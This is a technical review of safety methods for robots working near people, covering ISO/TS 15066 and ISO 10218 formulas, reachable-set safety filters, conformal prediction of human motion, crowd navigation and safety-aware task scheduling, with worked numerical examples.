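In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that share a space with people. It covers four methods. In one, the robot stands still while a person is in the shared area. In another, it moves only while a person guides it by hand. The other two let the robot move by itself near people. Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot must stop before a person can touch it. Under power and force limiting, the robot and the person may touch, but the robot must move gently enough not to injure the person.

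Speed and separation monitoring depends on the protective separation distance, the smallest gap the robot may leave while it is moving. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out the formula:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is the distance the person can cover before the robot stops. By default, it is 1.6 m/s times the sum of the robot's reaction time and stopping time. S_r is how far the robot travels while it reacts, and S_s is its braking distance. C is how far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it, and Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

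Suppose a robot moves at 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and then takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 m to stop. The last three terms add up to 0.2 m.

S = 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) + 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 1.09 m

The person's movement accounts for 0.64 m of this, more than everything else together. The formula assumes that they walk straight at the robot, rather than predicting where they will go. Walking speed may be too low for someone who reaches out. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), ISO 13855, the general standard on safety distances, uses 1.6 m/s for a walking body but 2.0 m/s for a hand or arm. At 2.0 m/s, the example requires a separation of 1.25 m.

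The robot does not have to stop as soon as somebody comes within 1.09 m. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) turns the required distance into a speed limit, so the robot can slow down as the person approaches. If the robot in the example always brakes at the same rate, its limits are:

| Distance to the person | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
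| 1.50 m | 1.43 m/s |
| 1.09 m | 1.00 m/s |
| 0.80 m | 0.65 m/s |
| 0.50 m | 0.23 m/s |
| 0.36 m | 0 |

The calculated distance is only as reliable as its inputs. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives a distance of 0.236 m, before sensor allowances, for a UR10e robot arm moving at 5 m/s. This assumes that the arm stops in 100 ms and 50 mm, but braking steadily from that speed in 100 ms would take 250 mm. Using 250 mm instead raises the distance to about 0.44 m.

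The numbers used to calculate a safe distance can also change as a machine ages. In an example from *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), a robot's reaction time grows by 60 milliseconds, its braking weakens and the uncertainty in its sensor measurements grows by 10 cm. The required distance rises from about 1.90 m to 2.86 m, with weaker braking causing 0.70 m of the increase. A person 2 m away, who was just far enough from the robot before, is now 86 cm too close. Stopping times are even harder to bound for a humanoid robot, because they depend on how it is balancing at that moment.

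Ordinary sensors also treat a delivery vehicle that enters the area as a person. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose using thermal cameras to tell people from machines, so that the robot can come closer to machines. This would save time, but clothing and helmets hide much of the body's heat, so the system could mistake a person for a machine and give them less protection.

### When contact is allowed

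A person who helps a robot carry a heavy part is always within a metre of it, so speed and separation monitoring would keep the robot still. Power and force limiting lets the two work together by capping how hard the robot can hit the person. The caps differ between body parts, and a designer can express them as force, pressure or energy.

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) sets limits on the arm's kinetic energy. In one test, the arm's effective mass at the point of contact was 4.26 kg, so it struck like a loose object of that mass. Since kinetic energy is ½mv², each limit corresponds to a maximum speed for that arm.

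| Contact | Energy limit | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt part against the chest | 1.6 J | 0.87 m/s |
| Blunt part against the hand | 0.49 J | 0.48 m/s |
| Blunt part against the face | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s |
| Sharp edge against a hand that can move away | 0.375 J | 0.42 m/s |
| Sharp edge against a trapped hand | 0.02 J | 0.10 m/s |

The limits for blunt contact come from the ISO standard, and those for sharp edges come from injury experiments. The standard also offers a simpler option that counts any contact as safe if the robot moves at less than 0.25 m/s. At that speed, the arm in the table has 0.13 J of kinetic energy, which is more than the limit for the face and over six times the limit for a hand trapped against an edge. Thumm and colleagues conclude that the simpler option does not guarantee safety for every robot. Their own limits are also uncertain because results vary widely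 across studies of pain and injury.

Factories typically fix the robot's speed for the worst collision possible at that workplace, according to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*. That speed therefore depends on which collisions the designers consider possible. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory robot that slowed to 70 per cent of its normal speed near people. At that speed, its energy peaked at 0.295 J, within the limits for hands, arms and torso. The analysis left out the head, which the designers did not expect to be exposed. Meeting the limit for the face would have required about 43 per cent of normal speed, so the robot complied only on the assumption that nobody would lean into its path.

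### The 2025 standard

ISO has since moved these rules into its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the 2025 edition with the earlier documents. The formulas for the separation distance are now in a binding annex of Part 2, which covers complete installations. The limits for 29 regions of the body are in an informative (non-binding) annex, but the main text refers to it, so in practice designers can't ignore it. Installers who allow contact must measure the forces and pressures and assess contact with the head or face separately.

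The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot", because safety depends on the whole application. An arm that is harmless with a soft gripper can be dangerous with a blade. For all but the smallest and slowest robots, the safety functions must generally reach performance level d, which corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

ISO 10218 doesn't apply to domestic robots or to service robots that deal with the public. It also excludes places where the public or non-working adults have access (ISO, 2025). A robot that helps someone cook at home may use the same formulas, but the standard doesn't require it to. Hartmann and colleagues found that the standard had absorbed ISO/TS 15066, although ISO's page still describes ISO/TS 15066 as a complement to the new edition.

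### Reachable sets and a stop in reserve

A fixed distance can be too cautious because it ignores direction. A hand 40 cm from a robot arm may be in no danger if the arm is moving away from it. Reachable sets allow a more precise check. If a hand can move at up to 1.6 m/s and the camera locates it to within 2 cm, then for the next 0.3 seconds the hand must stay inside a ball of radius 50 cm around its measured position. The robot can compute a similar region for every part of the body and every segment of its arm.

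The robot usually can't compute these regions exactly, so it uses simple shapes that are slightly too large. Thumm and colleagues use capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends. With oversized shapes, the robot may stop unnecessarily, but it will not miss a possible collision.

The safety filter SARA shield checks the planned motion in every control cycle. It combines the next short step of the plan with a braking manoeuvre that would stop the arm along the same path. Then it computes where the arm and the person could be at each moment until the arm has stopped. If the two regions never overlap, the arm executes the step. Otherwise, it carries out the braking manoeuvre that passed the check in an earlier cycle.

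Suppose a hand is 60 cm from the arm, and the arm would move 8 cm towards it before coming to rest 0.3 seconds from now. The hand could cover up to 50 cm in that time, including measurement error, so the step is safe if the gap is at least 58 cm, which it is. If the hand then comes 3 cm closer, the gap is too small for the arm to continue at the same speed. The arm brakes, using a stop that the controller had already verified when there was enough room.

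This reasoning extends to any length of time by induction. The robot starts at rest, which counts as safe, and takes a step only if it has a verified way to stop afterwards. If a check fails, the robot can still use the last verified stop. The method works with any planner, including one with badly wrong beliefs about the person. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022) used it to protect people from a robot that learned its behaviour by trial and error.

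### What the filter guarantees

In its strictest mode, the filter guarantees that the arm will be at rest before a person can touch it. The person can still walk into the stationary arm, and may cut themselves if it is holding a blade. Stopping may also be the wrong response if the arm is supporting something heavy that the person can't hold alone.

Other modes allow contact while the arm is moving. The version in *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a set of simulated training tasks, slows the arm to 5 mm/s before any contact. The later version by Thumm and colleagues lets the arm move faster, provided its energy stays below the limit for whichever body part it could hit. It also checks whether the arm could trap that body part, because trapped skin tolerates much less energy. It rules out trapping if the person can't reach the table or wall, if the gap is wider than the body part, or if the arm is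 moving away from the surface. When both hands could be in the same gap, it adds their widths together.

To check the limits, the researchers made 100 measurements of the arm pressing against a force sensor, with four shapes of tool and sensor settings for five parts of the body. None exceeded the permitted force. They then had the arm hit a pendulum 150 times at different energy settings, and the pendulum never gained more energy than the setting allowed. In the force tests, they told the robot where the body part was, so those tests do not measure whether the robot could locate it.

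The guarantee holds only under several assumptions:

- No part of the body approaches the robot at more than 1.6 m/s.
- The errors and delays in measuring the person's position stay within known bounds.
- The arm follows its planned path to within a known error.
- In the mode that allows contact, the robot has a map of everything it could trap someone against.
- In that mode, people do not move into the arm in a way that makes the impact harder.

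The last assumption leaves out a common kind of accident. If a hand moving at 1.6 m/s meets an arm moving at 0.4 m/s in the opposite direction, they collide at 2 m/s, but the energy check counts only the arm's 0.4 m/s. The speed limit can also fail. ISO 13855 gives a speed of 2.0 m/s for reaching. In the example above, a hand moving that fast could cover 62 cm instead of 50 cm, and the arm might still be moving when they met.

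### Measuring trust in the robot's own model

Worst-case regions work well for an arm that can stop in a fraction of a second, but they grow quickly over longer periods. A person who can walk at 1.6 m/s could be anywhere within 3.2 m after two seconds, which covers most of a room. A robot that has to plan that far ahead needs to estimate where the person is likely to go.

Fisac and colleagues developed their method for a small quadcopter that flies at up to 0.25 m/s, much slower than a person walks. They predict the person's path with the noisily rational model but interpret β as a measure of how far the robot can rely on that model. For example, a person may sensibly walk around a coffee spill that is missing from the robot's model. The model gives this detour a low probability, so the robot should become less certain of where the person will go next.

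The robot therefore treats β as hidden and updates its belief after each movement:

b′(β) ∝ P(u | x, β) · b(β)

Here u is the person's latest movement and x is their position. Suppose the robot expects someone to walk straight to a door, and a step straight ahead is worth 0.5 more to them than a step to the side. The robot considers two values of β, 10 and 0.1, which are equally likely at first.

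| What the person has done | Belief that β = 10 | Probability that the next step is straight ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Five steps straight ahead | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Then one step to the side | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| Then another step to the side | 0.01 | 0.51 |

A robot with β fixed at 10 would still put the probability at 0.99 after both sidesteps. The real system uses about ten values of β. It also slowly moves the belief back towards equal probabilities, so old observations count for less and trust in the model can recover.

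This method helps with the problem of missing goals described earlier. A robot that estimates β can detect when no destination on its list explains the person's path, and then widen its forecast.

Even when the robot correctly concludes that it can't predict the person and widens its forecast, it may still give too little probability to the path they take. When β is close to zero, the modelled person picks a new direction at random for every step, so after ten one-metre steps they will typically be about 3 m from where they started. A person walking straight to a destination the robot doesn't know will be 10 m away.

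### The quadcopter's safety certificate

The quadcopter can also stray from its planned path. For each planned position, Fisac and colleagues first calculate a surrounding box that the quadcopter will not leave, even under the worst disturbances in their model. The planner then calculates the probability that the person will be close enough to collide with any point in the box, and rejects the plan if this exceeds 1 per cent at any moment. The certificate therefore accounts for the quadcopter's worst-case deviation under the model, but only limits the probability of a collision with the person.

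The true risk of a whole flight can be higher than 1 per cent. If the probability of a collision is 0.8 per cent at each of five moments, the planner uses the highest of these figures and accepts the path. But if the five risks come from different paths the person might take, the total is 4 per cent. Fisac and colleagues chose this approximation because the exact calculation is too slow, and acknowledge that it is optimistic. They reply that the robot keeps replanning, so it can change course when the estimated risk rises, but this helps only if the new information arrives while the robot still has time to react.

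They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated the quadcopter's flight around each one. They compared the adaptive robot with two others, one with β fixed at 0.05 and one with β fixed at 10.

| Situation | Distance kept from the person | Flight time |
|---|---|---|
| The model was right | Similar for all three | No clear penalty for adapting |
| The person avoided a spill the robot didn't know about | Adaptive robot usually kept farther away | Adaptive robot was faster |
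| The person walked to an unknown destination | Similar for all three | Adaptive robot was several seconds faster |

The robot that always assumed a low β, meaning low confidence in its model of the person, was not the safest, so assuming a low β does not replace estimating it. The people in the recordings could not respond to the quadcopter because the researchers added it later. The flight with a real quadcopter was only a demonstration.

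### Calibrating a forecast on past errors

The quadcopter's certificate is reliable only if its model gives accurate probabilities. Conformal prediction avoids this requirement by measuring how wrong a model has been on examples outside its training data. It then draws a region, called a prediction set, around each new forecast, making it large enough to cover most of the errors it measured.

Suppose a model predicts where a hand will be in 0.4 seconds, and the designer wants a region that contains the hand 90 per cent of the time. The designer takes 99 recorded movements that the model was not trained on and measures the prediction error for each. The 90th smallest error, say 12 cm, becomes the radius of a sphere that the robot draws around each new predicted position.

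If the new movement is of the same kind as the recorded ones, the method works because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, and so falls in the first 90 places 90 per cent of the time. In general, with n recordings and an allowed miss rate ε, the designer uses the error ranked (1 − ε)(n + 1), rounded up. The guarantee still holds with a poor model, but the regions are larger.

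Very high reliability requires a lot of data. A miss rate of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 recordings, because with fewer, the rank given by the formula is larger than the number of errors in the list.

The regions can also adapt to each situation. The designer divides each error by the model's uncertainty estimate for that prediction, ranks the results and chooses one. If the chosen value is 3, the robot draws a 6 cm sphere when the estimate is 2 cm, and a 15 cm sphere when something blocks the camera's view and the estimate rises to 5 cm.

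### From camera images to a safety filter

Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, combined this method with SARA shield. Their system estimates the positions of 13 of the person's joints from camera images and uses the last two seconds of movement to forecast the next 0.4 seconds. It draws a sphere around each predicted joint position, calibrated so that the actual joint falls outside it 1 time in 10,000, and joins the spheres into capsules. SARA shield then checks the robot's motion against these capsules instead of assuming that people can move at full speed in any direction.

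They tested the forecasts on Human3.6M, a public collection of recorded human movement. To estimate how often the system would fail dangerously, they took the forecasts in which at least one joint had left its sphere and replayed them 265 billion times at random positions around a simulated robot. The main version of the system had four dangerous failures, meaning contacts during a motion that the filter had approved.

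| Method | Median volume of the regions | Joint outside its region | Upper bound on dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person can move at 2.0 m/s in any direction | 0.69 m³ | 1 in 200,000 | 0.16 |
| Calibrated for each joint and moment | 0.09 m³ | 1 in 6,300 | 0.95 |
| Calibrated for the whole forecast at once | 0.41 m³ | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02 |
| Model's own uncertainty, not calibrated | 0.01 m³ | 1 in 150 | 16,000 |

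The main version, in the second row, has regions 7.6 times smaller than the worst-case method and just meets the limit of one dangerous failure per million hours. The last row shows how misleading a model's own confidence can be. Calibrating for the whole forecast is far more reliable, but the largest 5 per cent of its regions exceed 6.35 m³, compared with 3.24 m³ for the worst-case method.

Meeting the failure limit is not enough for performance level d. The relevant standard also requires safeguards against hardware and software faults, and this system has no backup if its single processing chain fails. The calculation takes about 66 milliseconds, during which a hand moving at 2.0 m/s covers 13 cm. Thumm, Frei and colleagues list guaranteed response times as future work. They also tested the system on a real robot arm, which stopped every time before the operator could reach it.

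### Will future people resemble the recorded ones?

Conformal prediction assumes that new movements and the calibration data are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Thumm, Frei and colleagues trained their model on five people, calibrated it on recordings of a sixth and tested it on a seventh. The main version missed 1 time in 6,300 instead of the intended 1 in 10,000, perhaps because the sixth and seventh people moved differently from each other. A worker with a tremor or a limp could differ much more from both of them.

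The researchers also left out test movements in which any part of the body exceeded 2.0 m/s, because the worst-case method assumes that this never happens. Their figures therefore don't cover someone who stumbles or snatches a hand away faster than that. The estimated failure rate also depends on how long the person is in the robot's path, which was 2.3 minutes per hour in the simulation. Someone who shares a bench with a robot might be in its path for most of the hour, which would probably push the system over the limit.

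Even when the recordings are representative, the guarantee holds only on average over all movements. Suppose 1 per cent of movements are stumbles and every miss happens during one. An overall miss rate of 1 in 10,000 then means the robot's predictions are wrong in 1 of every 100 stumbles, when the person most needs protection.

One response is to detect unfamiliar situations. A monitor compares each camera image and each sequence of movements with the data the model learned from. When an image looks unfamiliar, the robot uses its earlier forecast of the person's position instead. This reduced interruptions, but the robot then relies on forecasts that the calibration did not cover. The monitor was very good at recognising images from a collection of tiger poses as unfamiliar. However, it removed only 2 of the 436 failed forecasts in the safety test, apparently because most of the failures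 involved movements that looked ordinary.

### People who react to the robot

People also change their behaviour in response to the robot. The simulation combined recorded human movements with a robot that the people had never seen, so nobody could flinch, step aside or reach past it. Recording people beside a real robot would help, but only if the robot kept behaving as it did during the recording.

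Suppose a designer records workers next to a slow, cautious arm, and only 1 movement in 10,000 is a sudden flinch that the model can't predict. Smaller prediction sets then allow the arm to pass closer and faster. If workers then flinch in 1 movement in 100, the miss rate could rise from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. The designer can record the workers again and recalibrate, but the new sets will change the robot's motion, and people may react differently again. The designer could address this by changing the robot's behaviour in small steps and checking the miss rate after each one, but this needs a great deal of data when the permitted failures are so rare.

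A second layer of protection could limit the harm from a wrong forecast. The robot could use prediction sets to decide when to slow down, but keep its energy below the injury limits whenever the worst-case reachable set shows that contact is possible. An unexpected movement might then cause contact without injury. Thumm, Frei and colleagues tested only the mode that rules out contact with a moving arm, so their results don't show how well this combination would work. The combination would also lose some of the speed gained from the smaller sets.

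### Checking what the robot will learn in time

An ordinary filter checks the robot's whole plan against everything the robot considers possible now, even though the robot will know more a moment later. Suppose a person may reach for either the screws on the left or the clips on the right, and the robot plans to move its arm past on the right. The filter will block this plan because the person might reach for the clips. But the first part of the motion could be safe in both cases, and by the end of that part the robot may be able to tell which way the person's hand is moving.

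A learning-aware filter takes this into account by treating the robot's belief as part of the state, alongside the positions of the arm and the person. It predicts how each possible movement will change the belief and what the robot will then do. The planner by Hu and Fisac described earlier uses similar reasoning to decide when a probe is worthwhile, but it only penalises collisions, whereas a filter must ensure that the robot can still avoid them.

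Safety is hardest to ensure when a person's early movements are misleading, whether by accident or on purpose. Suppose the hand starts towards the screws, the robot becomes confident in that prediction and moves in, and the hand then turns towards the clips. If the robot needs 0.4 seconds to detect the turn and stop, and the hand needs 0.5 seconds to reach the arm's path, the motion is safe. If the hand needs only 0.35 seconds, the filter should make the arm start more slowly or wait. The filter has to run this check for the most misleading movement the person could make, because otherwise the robot could learn a wrong prediction from that movement and act on it unsafely.

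This would test Fisac and colleagues' argument about replanning, because the filter would calculate whether the new information arrives soon enough. The drawback is the amount of computation. If the positions of a hand and the tip of the arm each have three coordinates, and each coordinate has 20 possible values, there are 64 million combinations. Adding a belief about three explanations takes two more numbers, and at 20 values each that makes 25.6 billion. Designers would have to approximate the answer, and an approximation can miss a movement that causes a collision. The filter also relies on a fixed rule for how the robot learns, so designers would have to repeat the whole analysis whenever they updated the prediction software.

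## Weighing speed against safety

Suppose a delivery robot and a picker reach the same narrow warehouse aisle at once. If the robot goes first and the picker yields, the robot saves 3 seconds compared with waiting. If the picker keeps walking, the robot has to stop and back out, which loses 10 seconds. If p is the probability that the picker yields, going first saves an average of

3p − 10(1 − p) = 13p − 10

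seconds, so time alone favours going when p is above 0.77. Now suppose that one refusal in a thousand ends in contact, and the warehouse permits contact in one encounter in ten thousand. The risk of going first is (1 − p)/1,000, so p has to be at least 0.9. Between 0.77 and 0.9, going first would save time on average but break the limit.

### Four ways to state the trade-off

A designer can penalize contact in the robot's reward function, cap the probability of contact, or require that contact be impossible under stated limits on how people move. The designer can also let a fast planner choose the robot's motions and have a separate safety filter override unsafe ones.

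| Formulation | What it needs to know about the person | When the robot goes first |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for risk | Probability of yielding | p above 0.87, if a contact counts as 10,000 lost seconds |
| Limit on the probability of harm | Probability of yielding | p of at least 0.9 |
| Worst-case requirement | How fast they can move | Never, because a refusal could lead to contact |
| Fast planner with a filter | Probability of yielding for the planner, top speed for the filter | p above 0.77, if the filter can stop the robot in time |

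In this example, a penalty that counts a contact as 17,000 lost seconds reproduces the limit, so the robot goes first when p is above 0.9. But the match holds only for these stakes. On an urgent job where going first saves 30 seconds, the same penalty lets the robot go first when p is only 0.47, with a contact risk of about 5 in 10,000.

Yusuf, Nasir and Khan (2026), in *Stochastic Decision-Making Framework for Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Applications*, use a cost function that adds a weighted penalty for unfinished work to a weighted penalty for closeness to the person. They draw three circles around the person, for normal work, outstretched arms and a fall. Staying outside the largest is safest but leaves the robot little room to work. The robot estimates the person's aggression and motivation from their posture and movement, and the penalty for closeness rises if they seem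 aggressive. The method needs probabilities that link movement to mood, which Yusuf and colleagues leave for others to calculate or learn. The robot may also be inside the largest circle when a calm person trips.

A probability limit stays the same however urgent the job is, but small risks add up. A robot that has 1,000 encounters a day, each at the permitted risk, will touch somebody about once every ten days. The limit also depends on the model's estimates for rare behaviour, which are the hardest to check. Hu, Nakamura and Fisac (2021) point out in *SHARP* that penalties and probability limits can both fail when a person does something the model considers unlikely.

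A worst-case requirement avoids this problem because it doesn't use the probability of yielding. The robot therefore waits even for people who yield 98 per cent of the time, although going first would save 2.7 seconds on average. People may also learn that it always waits and stop making room for it. The requirement still fails if somebody moves faster than the designer assumed.

With a separate filter, misjudging the picker's willingness to cooperate mostly wastes time, because the filter can stop the robot if the picker keeps walking. If the filter reduces contacts from one in a thousand refusals to one in ten thousand, the robot meets the warehouse's limit whatever the value of p, and can choose its motion based on time alone. Better braking may therefore gain as much speed as better prediction. The filter can still fail in the ways described earlier, and the robot will be slow if the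 planner keeps choosing motions that the filter blocks.

### How much speed a better estimate buys

Suppose half of the pickers are attentive and yield 98 per cent of the time, and the other half are distracted and yield 62 per cent. A robot that can't tell them apart has to use the average, 80 per cent, so the limit makes it wait for everyone. With a camera that recognises attentive people, the robot can go first more often.

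| Accuracy of the camera | Probability of yielding if the person looks attentive | Average time saved per encounter |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.80 | 0 s |
| 75% | 0.89 | 0 s |
| 90% | 0.94 | 1.1 s |
| 100% | 0.98 | 1.4 s |

The 75 per cent camera is informative, but it saves no time because 0.89 is still below the limit. With a perfect camera, the robot goes first in half of its encounters and its average contact risk is 1 in 100,000. A robot that considered only time would go first in every encounter and save 0.4 seconds on average, but it would be slower than the robot with the perfect camera and its contact risk would be 20 times higher, at 2 in 10,000.

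An overconfident estimate makes the robot overstate the time it will save and understate the risk. Suppose the robot assumes that everyone has a 0.95 probability of yielding, when the true average is 0.80. It goes first every time because it calculates that this will save 2.35 seconds on average at half the permitted risk, but it saves only 0.4 seconds at twice the permitted risk.

Counting contacts will not reveal this error quickly, because after 1,000 encounters there is still an 82 per cent chance that the robot has touched nobody. Refusals are much more common. The first 100 encounters should produce about 20, compared with the 5 the robot predicted. Designers can therefore check an estimate of willingness much sooner by counting refusals.

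### The freezing robot problem

In the freezing robot problem, the planner finds no safe way through a crowd. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) argues that this happens once the surroundings are complex enough.

Uncertainty is one cause. Suppose two people are walking side by side towards a robot that is 0.6 m wide, with a gap of 1.5 m between them. If the possible error in each person's predicted position grows by 0.3 m for every second ahead, the gap that is certain to be free shrinks by 0.6 m per second. More than 1.5 seconds ahead, that gap is narrower than the robot. A robot that needs 3 seconds to reach the people will therefore not try to pass between them, even if they stay the same distance apart.

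As noted earlier, even a perfect forecast of each person doesn't solve the problem. In his doctoral thesis, Trautman shows why. The planner looks for the robot path r with the lowest expected cost,

J(r) = ∫ c(r, f₁, …, fₙ) p(f₁, …, fₙ | z) df

where f₁ to fₙ are the paths of the n people, z is what the robot has observed, and c is the length of the robot's path plus penalties for collisions. With a perfect forecast, the integral reduces to the cost of threading a path through n known ones. Each extra person takes up more of a fixed area, so the lowest possible cost keeps rising. Uncertainty spreads each person over more of the floor and only makes this worse. Accurate prediction therefore raises the density at which the robot freezes, but the robot still freezes.

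Suppose the gap in the example is only 0.5 m wide. A perfect forecast would show that the robot won't fit if both people keep to their course. But each of them would only have to move 5 cm to let it through, and people in a crowd make adjustments like this all the time. The forecast leaves out these adjustments because it treats people's paths as independent of the robot's.

### Predicting that people will make room

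Trautman and Krause's answer, interacting Gaussian processes, predicts everyone's path together, including the robot's. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over smooth curves, which here are whole paths. The method starts with a separate distribution for each person and for the robot, then multiplies them together with an interaction term ψ:

p(r, f₁, …, fₙ | z) ∝ ψ(r, f₁, …, fₙ) · p(r | z) · p(f₁ | z) · … · p(fₙ | z)

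For every pair of paths and every moment, ψ includes a factor 1 − α exp(−d²/2h²), where d is the distance between the paths at that moment, h sets the safety margin and α sets the strength of the effect. With α = 0.99 and h = 0.5 m, the factor is 0.01 if the two collide, 0.40 if they are 0.5 m apart and 0.99 if they are 1.5 m apart. Combinations of paths that bring people too close become very unlikely, and those in which everyone shifts slightly become more likely. The robot finds the most probable combination, takes the first step of its own path, and recalculates with new observations.

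Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, using a wheeled robot in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. The robot had to travel 6 m between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain. Overhead cameras tracked the diners, and the planner received data on the five people most likely to collide with the robot. The team completed 488 runs over three months. They counted a run as unsafe if the robot came within 1 m of somebody and neither was acting to avoid a collision. An operator then stopped the robot.

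| Controller | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|
| Predicts each person separately | 63% of 126 |
| Predicts cooperation, one goal per person | 28% of 89 |
| Predicts cooperation, several possible goals | 19% of 108 |
| Drives straight ahead and slows or stops for people | None, by design |
| Human with a remote control | None, by design |

The planner that predicted each person separately already allowed for several possible goals, but adding a model of cooperation cut its unsafe runs by more than two thirds. Without that model, the planner was too cautious to find a path through the middle of the crowd. This made the robot less safe, because it crept along the walls instead, where its steering wasn't precise enough to avoid collisions.

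The controller that only slowed or stopped avoided collisions by waiting, and above 0.55 people per square metre it did not move forward until the crowd thinned. At most densities, the better cooperative planner was nearly as fast as the human operators. The journal article on the same runs, *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015), describes the planner's performance as comparable with the operators' up to nearly 0.8 people per square metre. Above that density, all the planners consistently failed, and the operators also found the robot extremely hard to steer.

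An operator had to stay within a few metres of the robot on every run, which Trautman and colleagues say probably influenced the crowd. Diners may have made room for the operator as much as for the robot. Because the operator followed every planner, this affects the comparison between planners less than the absolute figures. Even the best planner needed an emergency stop in about one run in five, which would be unacceptable without someone there to press the button.

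### When cooperation does not come

Planning can also rely on too much cooperation from people. One way to model a crowd is to fix the robot's path and predict how everyone will move out of its way. Trautman rejects this approach because it assumes the robot can control the crowd, and warns that it would produce an "overaggressive and potentially dangerous" robot. His joint model treats the robot as one more member of the crowd, so the robot has to make room for others too.

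The joint model still starts from the assumption that everyone will cooperate. According to Trautman, if somebody doesn't see the robot or doesn't want to make room, evidence from their movements will eventually outweigh this assumption and the robot will go round them. Whether that happens soon enough depends on how strong the assumption was.

Suppose the robot is 90 per cent sure that an approaching person will step aside. It observes them four times a second, and at each observation a person who won't yield is twice as likely to be walking straight on as one who will. After four such observations, the probability that they will yield has fallen to 36 per cent and the robot brakes. The cafeteria robot drove at up to 0.3 m/s and took half a second to stop. If the person walks at 1.3 m/s, the gap shrinks by about 2.3 m between the first observation and the robot coming to rest. A robot that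 started out 99 per cent sure would need seven observations before braking, and the gap would shrink by 3.5 m. In a dense crowd, the person may be closer than that when the robot first has to decide.

Some people deliberately obstruct the robot. When a collision seemed imminent, the cooperative planner stopped the robot's forward motion and turned it on the spot to look for a way through. One diner noticed this and kept moving around to stay in front of it.

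### Saving time by staying out of the way

A robot arm at a workbench can often avoid a conflict with a person by taking a different route. In *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration*, Lasota and Shah (2015) had people do a shared task with a robot that planned its motions around them and with one that always took the shortest path.

| Measure | Change with the human-aware robot |
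|---|---|
| Time to complete the task | 5.57% less |
| Time when both were moving | 19.9% more |
| Human idle time | 2.96% less |
| Robot idle time | 17.3% less |
| Distance between person and robot | 15.1% more |

People also felt safer and more comfortable with the human-aware robot and were more satisfied with it as a teammate. The team saved time even though the robot no longer took the shortest path, because that path is slow if the robot has to wait halfway along it. The gain was a modest 5.57 per cent over a robot that ignored people when choosing its route. Keeping clear of people does not always save time, however. In the gift-box experiment described earlier, the controller that avoided every collision was also the slowest.

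A robot can also save time by changing the order of its jobs. Factory robots slow down near people according to rules that the manufacturer often keeps hidden. *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (Faroni, Spanò and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduler that learns the effect of these rules from experience. A neural network uses the positions and destinations of the robot and the person to predict the robot's average speed, as a fraction of full speed, over roughly the length of its next job. The robot then picks the available job with the highest predicted speed, without any change to the safety rules.

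The researchers trained the network on 90 minutes of data from a robot arm that put small items into four boxes while an operator packed, inspected and refilled. In one version of the test, a new box immediately replaced each full one, so the robot always had four to choose from. In the other, the robot had fewer choices as the boxes filled up.

| How the robot chose the next box | Time per item, always four choices | Time per item, fewer choices over time |
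|---|---|---|
| At random | 24.7 s | 24.9 s |
| In a fixed order | 26.8 s | 27.1 s |
| Furthest from the operator now | 24.5 s | 25.1 s |
| Highest predicted speed for the next job | 18.6 s | 20.2 s |
| Highest predicted speed over several jobs | 20.3 s | 20.7 s |

Choosing the box furthest from the operator was no better than choosing at random, because each job took about 14 seconds and the operator had often moved by then. The scheduler raised the robot's average speed in the first version from 60 to 74 per cent of full speed. These figures imply that an item would take 14 or 15 seconds at full speed, so the scheduler recovered more than half of the time lost to slowdowns. Looking several jobs ahead did not help, partly because the robot often had too little time to find a good plan.

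In a separate simulation, Faroni and colleagues gave the scheduler a wrong model of the safety rules. Jobs took 6 to 9 per cent longer than with the correct model, but still less time than with random choices. The method suits repetitive work, because the network has to learn where the operator goes during each operation. It also relied on the operator to press a button at the start of every operation. If the operator forgot, the robot would be slower, but the safety rules would still apply.

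Liu, de Winter and colleagues (2025), in *A Task-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Task-Motion Planner for Safe Human-Robot Cooperation*, also choose the order of jobs by learning, but they teach the robot with a reward:

r = α₀ · (job done) − α₁ · (goal blocked) − α₂ · (number of replans) − α₃ · (distance to the nearest job)

A person and a robot arm share a table of blocks and put them in a bin. One planner chooses where the arm should go next. A second checks whether the person's arms block the path and finds a new one only if they do, because frequent replanning made paths longer and caused more failures in tests. The first planner is penalised for replans, so it learns to stay away from busy parts of the table.

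Over 20 runs with each method, the trained robot chose fewer blocked jobs and replanned less often than robots that picked jobs at random, in a fixed order or from those free at the time. Liu and colleagues did not compare completion times or distances from the person, so the evidence for gains in speed and safety is indirect. During training, the person's arms appeared at random positions around a centre that changed between episodes, whereas real arms move continuously and react to the robot. The researchers showed the planner working with a real person only as a demonstration.

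### Planning with the filter in mind

The scheduler by Faroni and colleagues learns when the safety rules will slow the robot down. If a designer knows exactly how a filter works, the planner can include it in its calculations.

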